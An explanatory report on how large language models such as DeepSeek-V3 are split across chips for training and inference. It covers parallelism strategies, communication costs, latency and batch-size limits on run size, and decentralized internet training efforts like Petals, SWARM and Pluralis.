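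Sixteen bytes per parameter is a common figure, but it depends on the number formats. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on its training software, NVIDIA allows 18 bytes per parameter for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, because it counts the gradients at 32 bits instead of 16. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chips keep for the backward pass. For Llama, with texts of 8,000 tokens, NVIDIA puts activations at 5.6 TB, compared with 7.3 TB for everything else. Activations take a larger share for DeepSeek-V3. On 256 chips, it needs 199.5 GB per chip, including 131 GB for activations, while an H100 has only 80 GB.

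Engineers can save some memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. Doing so for whole layers adds about a third to the arithmetic, and in expert layers it would also repeat the traffic between chips. NVIDIA therefore recomputes only the steps that need little arithmetic, which saves 42 GB per chip and adds less than 5% to the arithmetic. Software can also copy activations to the computer's main memory while the chip works on something else. In one DeepSeek-V3 test, this cut memory use from 169 to 151 GB per chip and slowed training by 1.6%. Even with these savings, the model still has to be split across hundreds of chips.

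Chips can divide the work of training a model in four main ways: data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. To compare the traffic each one causes, suppose that 2,048 chips train DeepSeek-V3 at about 340 trillion FLOP/s each, the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s. Suppose also that they update the parameters once every 4 million tokens, which was the batch size of GPT-3 and the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Each step then takes 1.3 seconds. The chips form eight groups of 256, each of which holds one copy of the model and handles half a million tokens per step. DeepSeek's real arrangement may have differed, but the sizes are realistic.

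### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its own tokens, and the groups must average these gradients before they adjust any parameters so that the copies stay identical. They do this once per step, however many tokens the batch contains.

The exchange is an all-reduce, and it has two halves. With eight copies, each group takes charge of an eighth of the parameters, collects the other groups' gradients for that eighth and adds them up. Then it sends the finished eighth to everyone else. Each group therefore receives almost two numbers per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the volume per copy and step as

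2P(N − 1)/N

where P is the number of parameters and N the number of copies. For eight copies of DeepSeek-V3, that is 1.17 trillion numbers, or 2.3 TB at two bytes each. The 256 chips in a group share the load, so each receives about 9 GB. Over a 50 GB/s link this takes 0.18 seconds of the 1.3-second step. Most of it can happen in the background, because the gradients for the last layers are ready long before the backward pass reaches the first layers.

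A bigger batch makes each step longer without adding to this traffic, so the links have more time to carry it. Methods for training across distant sites let each copy of the model train independently for many steps between exchanges.

Data parallelism doesn't help a model fit into memory, because every chip stores all the parameters, gradients and running averages. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) does help, because the chips split these among themselves and each gathers a layer's full parameters only when it needs them. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture by a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the memory needed for a model with one billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism takes 16 GB on every chip. Splitting the running averages among N chips reduces this to 8 + 8/N GB. Splitting the gradients as well reduces it to 4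 + 12/N GB, and splitting everything to 16/N GB. But the chips then have to send each other parameters in every step.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer. A feed-forward block first turns a token's vector into a longer or shorter inner vector and then turns it back. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the inner width, each can calculate its own slice of the inner vector without help. On the way back, though, each chip has only part of every sum. The chips must add their parts together with an all-reduce before the next calculation can start, and the backward pass needs another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give the numbers that each chip receives as

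4Lbd(N − 1)/N

where L is the number of layers, b the number of tokens, d the model's width and N the number of chips sharing each matrix. For DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, eight chips sharing each matrix would each receive about 1.5 million numbers per token, or 3 MB. A copy of the model on 256 chips has 32 such groups to share its half a million tokens, so each chip receives about 48 GB per step. That is five times the traffic of the gradients.

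Even this estimate is too low for DeepSeek-V3, because the formula assumes that the chips calculate attention and the feed-forward block together, with one all-reduce for both. DeepSeek-V3 calculates them one after the other, so it would need about twice as much traffic, or 96 GB. At 50 GB/s, this would take 1.9 seconds, longer than the whole step. The chips also have less chance to compute during the transfer, because the next multiplication needs the completed sums. Epoch AI notes that developers use tensor parallelism only over very fast links with short delays, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

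In this formula, adding more chips to each matrix reduces the arithmetic per chip but not the traffic per chip. Cutting the matrices by both inner width and model width works better for large groups. In a dense model whose inner width is four times its model width, the two methods need the same traffic per chip at eight chips. At 64 chips, cutting both ways needs less than half as much traffic as cutting one way. For very large groups, the traffic per chip when cutting both ways falls with the square root of the number of chips, which is slower than the arithmetic falls.

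Experts are poorly suited to being split this way. Each of DeepSeek-V3's experts has an inner width of 2,048, so splitting one eight ways leaves pieces 256 wide. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices about 896 wide in every dimension to keep its arithmetic units busy. With much smaller matrices, those units are left waiting for data from memory.

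### Pipeline parallelism

Different chips can also hold different layers. A token's vector passes through the first stage, travels to the chips that hold the next few layers, and so on to the end. In the backward pass, gradients travel in the other direction. For S stages, the total traffic per step is

2bd(S − 1)

numbers. Nothing has to cross between chips except one vector per token at each boundary, so the volume is small. With DeepSeek-V3 in four stages, each boundary carries 14 KB per token in each direction. Each chip in the 256-chip group receives about 0.2 GB per step on average, a fiftieth of what the gradients need.

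The difficulty is keeping all the stages busy. If the whole batch went through together, only one stage out of four would be working at any moment. Software therefore cuts the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches, and sends them through one behind another. The last stage still has to wait for the first microbatch to arrive, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to come back. The share of time each stage sits idle is

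(S − 1)/(S − 1 + m)

With four pipeline stages, each chip is idle 27% of the time with eight microbatches and 9% with 32. But smaller microbatches use each chip less efficiently, because it must reread its parameters from memory for each microbatch.

Another option is to give each stage several separate runs of layers, so that every microbatch passes through the same chips more than once. NVIDIA's 256-chip setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses four stages and four passes. In the formula, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of microbatches by four, so eight microbatches leave the chips idle 9% of the time. The vectors cross 15 boundaries instead of three, but the traffic is still less than 1 GB per chip. A newer schedule, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph credit to Qi and colleagues (2024), removes the idle time by delaying calculations that no other stage is waiting for, but it takes about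 twice as much memory.

All these figures assume that the stages take equally long. DeepSeek-V3's stages naturally take different amounts of time, because its first three layers have no experts and it does extra work after the last layer. NVIDIA says it reduced the imbalance to below 1% when preparing the model for a 2026 industry benchmark, which made training 4% faster.

### Expert parallelism

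Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth kind of split, in which each chip holds some of the experts. Attention runs on one chip, but the experts that a token needs are usually on others. The chip sends the token's vector to each of them and gets a result back from each. The report on Megatron Core gives the numbers that each chip sends out per layer as

TKd(N − 1)/N

where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts each token uses, and N the number of chips that share the experts. Returning the results takes the same again, and the backward pass repeats both trips.

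*Expert parallelism*, an online reference page, works through an example for DeepSeek-V3 with 4,096 tokens on each chip and one expert per chip. Every token uses eight of the 256 experts, so each chip sends 32,640 vectors per layer, or 468 MB at 16 bits per number. All four trips total 1.9 GB per layer, and the model has 58 layers with experts.

The 256-chip group is divided into four stages, with 64 chips sharing the experts in each. Every chip receives about 51 GB per step, which at 50 GB/s takes about one second of a 1.3-second step. That fits the near-equal split between communication and computation in DeepSeek's own training runs.

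The amount of data each chip must send is also hard to predict, because the router chooses experts separately for each token. Software for exchanging data among chips is usually designed for sizes known in advance. PyTorch, the open-source project behind much AI training software, describes these exchanges as a large bottleneck when many chips share the experts. Some experts are also chosen more often than others, so a few chips can receive more than their share of the data while the rest wait.

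Developers can shrink the vectors before sending them. Open Athena's model reduces each vector from 6,144 numbers to 3,072, which halves the traffic. NVIDIA's software can send the outgoing vectors as 8-bit numbers, which would cut forward-pass traffic by a quarter.

In the layout above, sending tokens to the experts causes less traffic than bringing the experts to the tokens, as FSDP does. The experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V3 hold about 11 billion parameters, or 22.5 GB at 16 bits, and every chip would have to gather nearly all of them in each layer. Sending one token's vector to its eight experts and back takes 0.23 MB. Bringing the experts to the tokens would cause less traffic only if a chip had more than about 98,000 tokens, and it has fewer than 8,000 per step.

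Moving the tokens also saves memory, because a chip doesn't have to hold copies of experts stored on other chips. Open Athena first planned to use FSDP alone on one rack, and the largest model it could fit had 360 billion parameters. Expert parallelism raised this to 535 billion, with the same 23 billion active per token.

### Combining the four

Large training runs combine several forms of parallelism. According to Epoch AI, Falcon's developers used 8-way tensor parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 64 copies of the model, which takes 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 chips. The chip count is the product of the three numbers, but the traffic from each form depends mostly on how finely that form divides the work. Splitting moderately in several ways therefore causes less traffic than splitting very finely in one.

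Attention and experts suit different arrangements, because attention's large matrices divide well but each expert is too small to cut. Older software used one arrangement for both, so it could share the experts among no more chips than there were copies of the model. NVIDIA's software regroups the chips between the two parts of a layer. In its example, 256 chips form eight copies of the model for attention, with four stages, four-way tensor parallelism and long texts cut in two. For the experts, the 64 chips in each stage become a single group, and each chip holds a sixty-fourth of the experts.

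### What each link can carry

Chips exchange data over links of very different speeds. The table's speeds inside and between racks are for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips. Each chip can exchange 1.8 TB/s inside its rack, counting both directions, and NVIDIA lists the links between racks at 800 gigabits per second. The last two rows are examples, since long-distance and home connections vary widely. They assume a 10-terabit-per-second cable between two sites of 1,024 chips each, and a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

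| Link | Speed per chip, each way | Delay | Time to move 51 GB | Splitting it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An H100's own memory | 3.35 TB/s (reads and writes together) | well under 1 microsecond | 0.02 seconds | no split needed |
| Inside a rack (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among eight chips | 0.06 seconds | all four forms |
| Between racks | 100 GB/s | about 1 microsecond for one message over InfiniBand | 0.5 seconds | data and pipeline; expert only with difficulty |
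| Fibre between sites 1,000 km apart | 1.2 GB/s | 5 milliseconds | 42 seconds | data, and pipeline with few boundaries |
| Home broadband | 12.5 MB/s | about 20 milliseconds | over an hour | none, if chips exchange data at every step |

Each chip's 51 GB of expert traffic per step would take half a second on a link between racks, compared with 1.3 seconds for the step. At the 1,648 trillion FLOP/s that NVIDIA got from each Blackwell Ultra, 2,048 of these newer chips would finish a step in 0.26 seconds, so the expert traffic between racks would take about twice as long as the arithmetic. Inside a rack, it would take less than a quarter of the step. This is why NVIDIA keeps tensor and expert traffic inside the rack and sends out only the lighter gradient traffic, which is 9 GB per chip and would take 0.09 seconds between racks.

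Data parallelism could just about work between the two sites in the example. The copies at each site would first combine their gradients, and then the two sites would exchange a single set of 1.34 TB. At 10 terabits per second this takes 1.1 seconds, slightly less than a step on the older chips and about four times as long as a step on the newer ones. On the home connection, even one chip's share of the gradients would take 12 minutes to send.

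### How much time do the best clusters lose?

NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* reports that communication may take up more than half of DeepSeek-V3's training time without optimisation. The Megatron Core report puts the share at up to 60% when the experts are spread over several machines. The example layout gives a similar share. With 50 GB/s links and no overlap, a chip would spend about 1.2 seconds on expert traffic and gradients for every 1.3 seconds of calculation, or just under half its time. The 1.3 seconds comes from DeepSeek's measured speed, which already includes some waiting, so the real share would be higher.

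The main remedy is to calculate and communicate at the same time. While the vectors for one part of the batch are travelling, the chip works on another part. For the 2026 benchmark, NVIDIA's engineers overlapped nearly all the expert traffic with computation this way, which improved performance by 8%. In a separate test, replacing DeepSeek's communication library with NVIDIA's newer one improved performance by 14%. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* reports that redesigning communication and computation together raised throughput 1.41-fold in the company's own training on several NVIDIA racks.

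Open Athena's training run used 21.5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. To keep the exchanges a fixed size, the software limited how many tokens each expert could take, which dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. DeepSeek reached about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of its H800 chips.

Communication causes only part of this loss. Experts are small, so the chip has to start many small calculations, each with its own overhead, and it also spends time sorting tokens by expert. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama model but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and routing the tokens adds about 9% to the time for each layer, even after optimisation. Immature software also causes some of the loss. Software changes made NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 training 1.5 times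 as fast on the same racks in six months.

Adding more racks slows each chip much less than these figures might suggest. When NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 chips, each chip kept 98.5% of its speed. PyTorch reports 96% for AMD chips when going from 128 to 1,024. Both tests come from companies or projects with an interest in good results, but they fit the arithmetic. The heavy expert traffic is already there at 256 chips, and using four times as many chips mostly adds more copies of the model, which exchange only gradients.

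### How large can one training run get?

Copies of the model are easy to add, but developers can't keep adding them without also making the batch larger, and beyond some size the model learns little extra from a larger batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to find where this starts to limit training.

The simulation treats the model as a stack of feed-forward blocks, since these account for most of the arithmetic. It assumes training takes three months and uses 20 tokens per parameter. In the main scenario, the chips are H100s in boxes of eight, with NVLink inside each box and InfiniBand between them. For a given amount of training, the program tries the possible combinations of the four forms of splitting and picks the fastest.

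Under the 20-to-1 rule, the number of chips needed to finish in three months grows with the square of the model's size. But the arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows much more slowly, so each chip gets a smaller piece of each multiplication.

To see why small pieces are a problem, imagine a chip that holds a square block of parameters, D numbers on each side, and processes t tokens at a time. Over the forward and backward passes of a feed-forward block, it does 6D²t multiplications and receives 8Dt numbers from other chips. When the block shrinks, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the traffic. The two take equally long when

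D = 4C/3B

where C is the number of multiplications (each with an addition) that the chip can do per second and B the number of values it can receive per second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a whole box of eight H100s and get a block 26,400 numbers wide. DeepSeek-V3's vectors are only 7,168 numbers long. A developer who cut its matrices into pieces for different boxes would leave the chips waiting for the network most of the time.

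Newer hardware hasn't changed this much between racks, because the links and the chips have become faster together. A rough calculation for Blackwell Ultra, with its measured 1,648 trillion FLOP/s and a 100 GB/s link, gives a block about 22,000 numbers wide.

In the simulation, H100s training a dense model fall below 80% of the speed that a single GPU can sustain when the training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with about 15 trillion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models reach that threshold at 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Older A100s reach it slightly later than H100s on dense models, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 to the H100 than links and memory did.

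This limit is about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach it around the middle of 2028. Developers could exceed the limit by letting their chips sit idle more of the time.

### The latency wall

Delay sets a harder limit, because no number of extra chips can reduce it. A model with P parameters needs 20P training tokens, so with a batch of B tokens it takes 20P/B steps. In each step, the tokens have to pass through all L layers and back, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. That makes 4L operations that have to happen one after another. If each takes at least t seconds, the largest model that developers can train in time T has

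P = TB/(80Lt)

parameters. Epoch AI uses a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, three months and a delay of 9 microseconds. About half of the delay is the shortest time in which an A100 can do any matrix multiplication at all, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at 4.5 microseconds. The rest is an allowance for the network.

These numbers give about 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Such a model would need 2 billion steps in three months, or one every 4 milliseconds, and the 480 sequential operations alone take that long.

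A dense model with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train. This falls between the two limits, so the model could be trained, but the chips would be idle much of the time. Cotra's estimate for short training examples, corrected for better algorithms, is 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also between the limits. Her medium-horizon estimate, about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, exceeds the upper limit.

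In the simplified formulas, both limits rise with the square of the training time. A nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks makes sense, would raise them ninefold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Both of Cotra's figures would then be within reach, at least for an inefficient run.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that these estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. Some of their assumptions are clearly too optimistic. They assume each token goes to one expert and then straight on to the next layer, whereas DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to eight experts and back, which creates about 15 times as much traffic. They also assume that chips never fail. Foreman reports that Meta's 54-day training run for Llama on 16,000 H100s had 419 interruptions, about one every three hours, though the software recovered from 99% of them automatically.

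Better hardware could raise the first limit, especially if several things improve together. Cutting all delays by a factor of ten raises the simulated limit for dense models from 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP, and linking every H100 at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹. Money may be the tighter limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

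### Larger batches as a way out

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better training methods could help more than better hardware, especially methods that make larger batches useful. In their formulas, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. A batch ten times as large allows a hundred times as much training computation, because it gives each chip more work between exchanges and cuts the number of steps to a tenth.

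The catch is that larger batches stop being worthwhile. A gradient from a few tokens is a noisy guide to how the parameters should change, and adding tokens averages out the noise. Once the gradient is accurate enough, more tokens hardly improve it. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) proposed that the improvement from one step is

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + n/B)

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, B is the batch size and n measures the noise. When B equals n, a step achieves half of the maximum. Doubling the batch then raises this to two thirds, so the developer pays for twice as much computation per step and gets only a third more progress. The size at which the returns begin to fall off like this is the critical batch size.

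The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because a better model has fewer mistakes left to correct and it takes more text to tell which way to improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of the training computation, which is cautious compared with some experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the best batch size was 17.75 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 27 million tokens, nearly seven times the batch size in the example. According to Epoch AI, when the simulation uses that rule, efficiency falls at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

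An earlier DeepSeek study suggested even faster growth, which would move the limit to 3 × 10³³. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of the models in that study were small for the amount of text they trained on. They also suspect that leading AI companies have measured the critical batch size for large models but not published the results.

The limit already affects supercomputers at Argonne. Foreman says that their schedulers favour jobs of about 2,000 nodes (each with several chips), which pushes researchers towards batches above the critical size, where training speeds up less and becomes unstable. Researchers usually handle a larger batch by adjusting the parameters proportionally more at each step, but with an 80-billion-parameter model this made training break down at step 7 instead of step 29. Foreman recommends choosing the batch size first,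 then using tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism to occupy the remaining chips.

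## Why can't computers on the internet easily share one large model?

DeepSeek-V3 is too big for one gaming card but fits across 28. Many people own such cards, so strangers could in principle pool theirs to run or train a model this large. Their internet connections make this hard. A chip in a data centre can send about 100 GB per second to another rack, and a message arrives in about a microsecond. A home computer typically uploads at 60 megabits (7.5 MB) per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and its messages take tens of milliseconds to arrive.

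### Running DeepSeek-V3 on 28 home computers

Suppose 28 people each have an RTX 4090 that stores 1/28 of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter. Every message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, everyone uploads at 60 megabits per second, and one person asks the model a question.

With tensor parallelism, the machines must add up their partial results twice per layer, after attention and after the feed-forward block. In a model with 61 layers, that makes 122 exchanges for each token, one after another. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 6.1 seconds. This is a minimum, because software usually does each addition in two rounds of messages, which would double the delay.

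With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds about two whole layers and passes the token's vector to the next machine. The vector makes 27 hops along the chain, and one more message takes the chosen token back to the start. The 28 delays add up to 1.4 seconds. (Two expert layers nearly fill a 24 GB card, so a real chain would need a couple more machines, each adding another 50 milliseconds.)

| How the machines split the model | Delay per token | Time spent uploading data |
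|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 6.1 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Expert parallelism | 5.8 seconds | about 1 second |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1.4 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Delay accounts for most of the time in every row. One token's vector is only 14 KB, which a home connection uploads in 2 milliseconds. Ten times the bandwidth would save the pipeline less than 0.05 seconds per token, while halving the delay would save 0.7 seconds.

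Even the pipeline generates only about 0.7 tokens a second, so an answer of 300 tokens would take more than seven minutes. Shortening the chain helps most. Storing the model at 4 bits per weight would let it fit on 14 cards, which would halve the delay. Axel Labs's single computer, which kept most of a slightly larger model in main memory, generated tokens about 60 times as fast as the 28-machine chain would. A single user would do better to buy more memory than to borrow graphics cards from 27 other people.

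### Serving many people at once

In the chain of 28, each card works for about a millisecond per token and then waits for well over a second, during which it could process other people's tokens. Upload speed would then limit the group to about 520 tokens a second in total, because a 60-megabit connection can send about 520 of these vectors a second. That would be enough for about 750 people at 0.7 tokens a second each, if the group had extra cards to hold all their conversations. Distant computers therefore suit jobs where nobody is waiting for the next word, such as summarising a large set of documents overnight.

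Petals, which Alexander Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2022, was an early program of this kind. It is open-source software that lets people run or fine-tune large models together over the internet. Each machine holds consecutive layers of the model, and the software reassigns layers as machines come and go. To reduce traffic, it rounds the vectors to fewer bits before sending them.

In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) used Petals to measure how the distance between machines affects communication time. They split a 30-billion-parameter Llama model among three RTX 5090 cards and processed 32 requests at a time. Sending data between machines took 10 milliseconds, or 18% of the running time, when the cards were in one data centre, and 58 milliseconds, or 57%, when they were in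 Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

The team then built a program called BloomBee on top of Petals. In a test with one card each in California, New Jersey and Canada, Petals generated 89 tokens a second and BloomBee 108, or about three a second for each of 32 requests. The Llama model needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, but it has no idle experts to store, so it fits on three machines and its vectors make far fewer hops.

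BloomBee's gains come partly from shortening the chain. It can move the KV cache to main memory, which let the Llama model run on two cards instead of three and raised its output by 22% on 20-megabit links. It also splits the 32 requests into smaller groups, so that a card can work on one group while it sends another, and compresses the vectors without losing any information. In each 16-bit number, the byte that holds the sign and rough size repeats far more often than the other byte, so BloomBee compresses the two kinds of byte separately, which cut the traffic by a quarter. On 20-megabit links, smaller groups and compression together raised output by 76%.

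For most of these tests, Chen and colleagues slowed the links within a single cluster to between 20 and 500 megabits a second. This imitates limited bandwidth but apparently not the longer delay between distant computers, so the results probably understate the effect of delay.

Guessing several tokens ahead can also save trips. A small model on the user's computer proposes the tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass along the chain. In a data centre this raised BloomBee's output by 12.5%, but on 250-megabit links it reduced output from 95 to 75 tokens a second, because the machines have to send a vector for every guess, including wrong ones.

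Chen and colleagues derive a formula for when guessing saves time. If the small model proposes N tokens and the large one accepts a of them, each hop saves a − 1 delays but carries N − a extra vectors for every request. Suppose the large model accepts three out of eight guesses in the chain of 28 homes. With one user, each hop saves 100 milliseconds of delay and adds about 10 milliseconds of uploads. With 32 users at once, the extra uploads take about 300 milliseconds, so guessing slows down everyone's answer.

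### Why training is limited by bandwidth

During training, the machines process a whole batch of text before they adjust any parameters, so the vectors for many tokens can travel together. Delays then matter very little, but the machines have to send a huge amount of data.

Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3's batch size at 63 million tokens. For each token, neighboring machines in the chain exchange a 14 KB vector going forward and a gradient of the same size coming back, or about 900 GB in each direction per step. At 60 megabits a second, uploading that much takes 33 hours. A machine in the middle of the chain uploads vectors to the next machine and gradients to the previous one, which takes 67 hours per step. Network delays add less than three seconds. By comparison, the 28 cards would take about 1.7 hours to do the arithmetic at peak speed.

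DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 such steps to train on its 14.8 trillion tokens. At 67 hours each, they would take 1,800 years. The 28 cards also couldn't hold the model during training, because it needs 10.7 TB of memory, which would fill about 450 of them.

With more machines, the group could run many pipelines side by side and give each a share of the batch. With 1,000 pipelines, each machine would need only four minutes per step to upload its vectors and gradients. But every stage of the model would then exist in 1,000 copies, which have to average their parameter gradients to stay identical. Each machine holds 24 billion parameters, so it would have to upload about 96 GB for this averaging. That takes 3.6 hours per step, however many pipelines there are. Beyond about 19 pipelines, this exchange takes longer than passing vectors between layers. At 3.6 hours per step, training would still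 take 95 years.

Copies of a model can also work alone for many steps and exchange their results rarely, which helps whether each machine holds a whole model or only a part. But the vectors that pass between layers have to be sent right away, because the next layer can't run without them. To split a model across the internet, developers have to make those vectors smaller or give each machine more arithmetic to do per vector.

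### Larger models suffer relatively less

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for splitting models over slow connections. It points out that arithmetic grows faster than network traffic as a model gets wider. In its example, each layer of a pipeline multiplies n vectors by an n × n matrix. This takes about n³ multiplications, but only n² numbers have to travel to the next machine. Doubling n makes the arithmetic eight times as large and the traffic four times as large. The paper calls this the square-cube law, after the rule that an object's volume grows faster than its surface area.

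Doubling the width of a dense model quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the traffic, so a given chip computes for longer between messages and can stay in use with a slower connection. In the 28-machine example, a home connection takes 40 times as long to upload a token's vector and gradient as the card takes to do its share of the arithmetic at peak speed. If the model were dense and twice as wide, the upload would take about 20 times as long as the arithmetic.

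Mixture-of-experts models lose much of this advantage. DeepSeek-V3 does an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same total size, which made it cheap to train in a data centre. But its vectors are just as long as those of a dense model of the same width, so it sends more data per calculation, which makes it harder to train over the internet. If all 671 billion parameters worked on every token, the connection would be too slow by a factor of only about two.

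The square-cube law helps tensor parallelism much less. Ryabinin and colleagues calculate that on 500-megabit connections, tensor parallelism would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 numbers wide, nine times the width of DeepSeek-V3. The law also doesn't help in the same way when copies of a model exchange gradients, because that traffic grows with the number of parameters.

Researchers tested SWARM by training a language model on T4 graphics cards, low-power chips that they rented as "preemptible" machines, which the cloud company can take back at any time. The network ran at less than 200 megabits a second, and the software rounded the numbers in the vectors to 8 bits. The model had about a billion parameters but reused its layers, so it needed about as much computation as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. Training it was easier than training that larger model, because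 the copies had to exchange gradients for only about a billion parameters.

### Machines that are slow or drop out

Home computers also crash, go to sleep and lose their connections. If each of 28 machines is available 99% of the time, a chain that needs all of them works only about 75% of the time. Two machines for each stage would raise this to 99.7%, if the software can switch between them. Unequal machines also slow the chain, since a fixed chain runs at the speed of its slowest machine.

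SWARM deals with both problems by assigning several machines to each stage and choosing a new route for every small piece of text. Programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, send each piece through one machine per stage. They track each machine's total working time and pick the one with the lowest total, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as much work. If a machine doesn't respond, the trainer temporarily stops using it and sends the text to another in the same stage. When a stage loses too many machines, others switch to it by downloading its current parameters. Training can continue as long as every stage has at least one working machine.

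Epoch AI considers bandwidth a more serious problem than unreliable hardware or the difficulty of trusting strangers, both of which it thinks good engineering can overcome. The experience of Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on volunteers' machines, mostly supports this, although coordinating the volunteers caused problems of its own.

### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Pluralis has argued since 2024 that the obstacles are practical, writing in *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) that no core technical barrier prevents people from training models together over the internet. The company's main contribution has been a way to shrink the vectors that pass between stages.

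The method relies on each layer adding something to a token's vector instead of replacing it. In the company's latest model, Pluralis-8B, each vector is 5,120 numbers long. Before training, the engineers chose about 51 directions in that space and built every layer to add only combinations of them. A vector arriving at a boundary between two machines therefore consists of a fixed starting vector, which both machines already have, plus some amount of each of the 51 directions. The sending machine transmits only the 51 amounts, and the receiving machine reconstructs the full vector exactly. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form.

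Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agora*, Pluralis's report on the model, that the uncompressed vectors for a text of 4,096 tokens total 671 megabits. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three seconds, or about 0.03 seconds if they are compressed a hundredfold.

No information is lost in transmission, but the model itself is restricted, because its layers can write in only 51 directions. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for the unrestricted version. Avraham and colleagues report that the restriction didn't slow learning in their tests. Another study gives some reason to expect that models can work with few directions. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2025), also from Pluralis, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues examined a finished 70-billion-parameter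 Llama model. They found that the keys inside its attention layers varied along very few directions, about 0.1% of the possible number by their measure. But attention uses keys internally, and the vectors that pass between layers may vary along more directions.

Other attempts have achieved much less compression. The method in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) learns the directions during training. In tests on models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters, it shrank the vectors by a factor of four to eight, while prediction error stayed within about 1 to 2% of an uncompressed model's.

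*ResBM* (2026) gives a rough target of 300-fold compression for a 1-gigabit connection to match a data centre's transfer times. This is an upper bound, because the square-cube law lowers the requirement for larger models. Vectors are also harder to compress than gradients, since an error in a vector affects every later layer.

### Training with volunteers

Pluralis first trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers, in a run called Node0. The volunteers' computers compressed their gradients, but machines running copies of the same stage of the model still had to finish exchanging them before each update. According to Avraham and colleagues, this wait became the main bottleneck.

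In the next run, the copies of each stage adjusted their parameters independently. Every 20 steps they averaged 5% of the parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. This run produced Pluralis-8B, a different model from the 8-billion-parameter one Epoch AI mentioned in December 2025.

The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and processed 500 billion tokens. Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Volunteers could join the five middle stages if they had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 megabits a second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a volunteer's connection might have to carry 113 to 186 megabits a second in each direction at busy times, so the 60-megabit home connections in the earlier example would probably have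 been too slow.

In total, 330 volunteer machines took part, about 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. A machine that joined usually had an out-of-date copy of the parameters, so it spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before its work counted. Around step 40,000 many machines left at once and the model's error rose, but the model recovered within a few thousand steps.

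The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Relative to the combined peak speed of its chips, that was 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves when training a Llama model of similar size. The graphics cards in the middle stages were busy less than half the time. Communication took about half as long as computation for a typical volunteer, but longer than computation for fast cards on slow connections. With vectors this small, bandwidth above the entry requirement made no difference, and delay and the type of card limited the speed.

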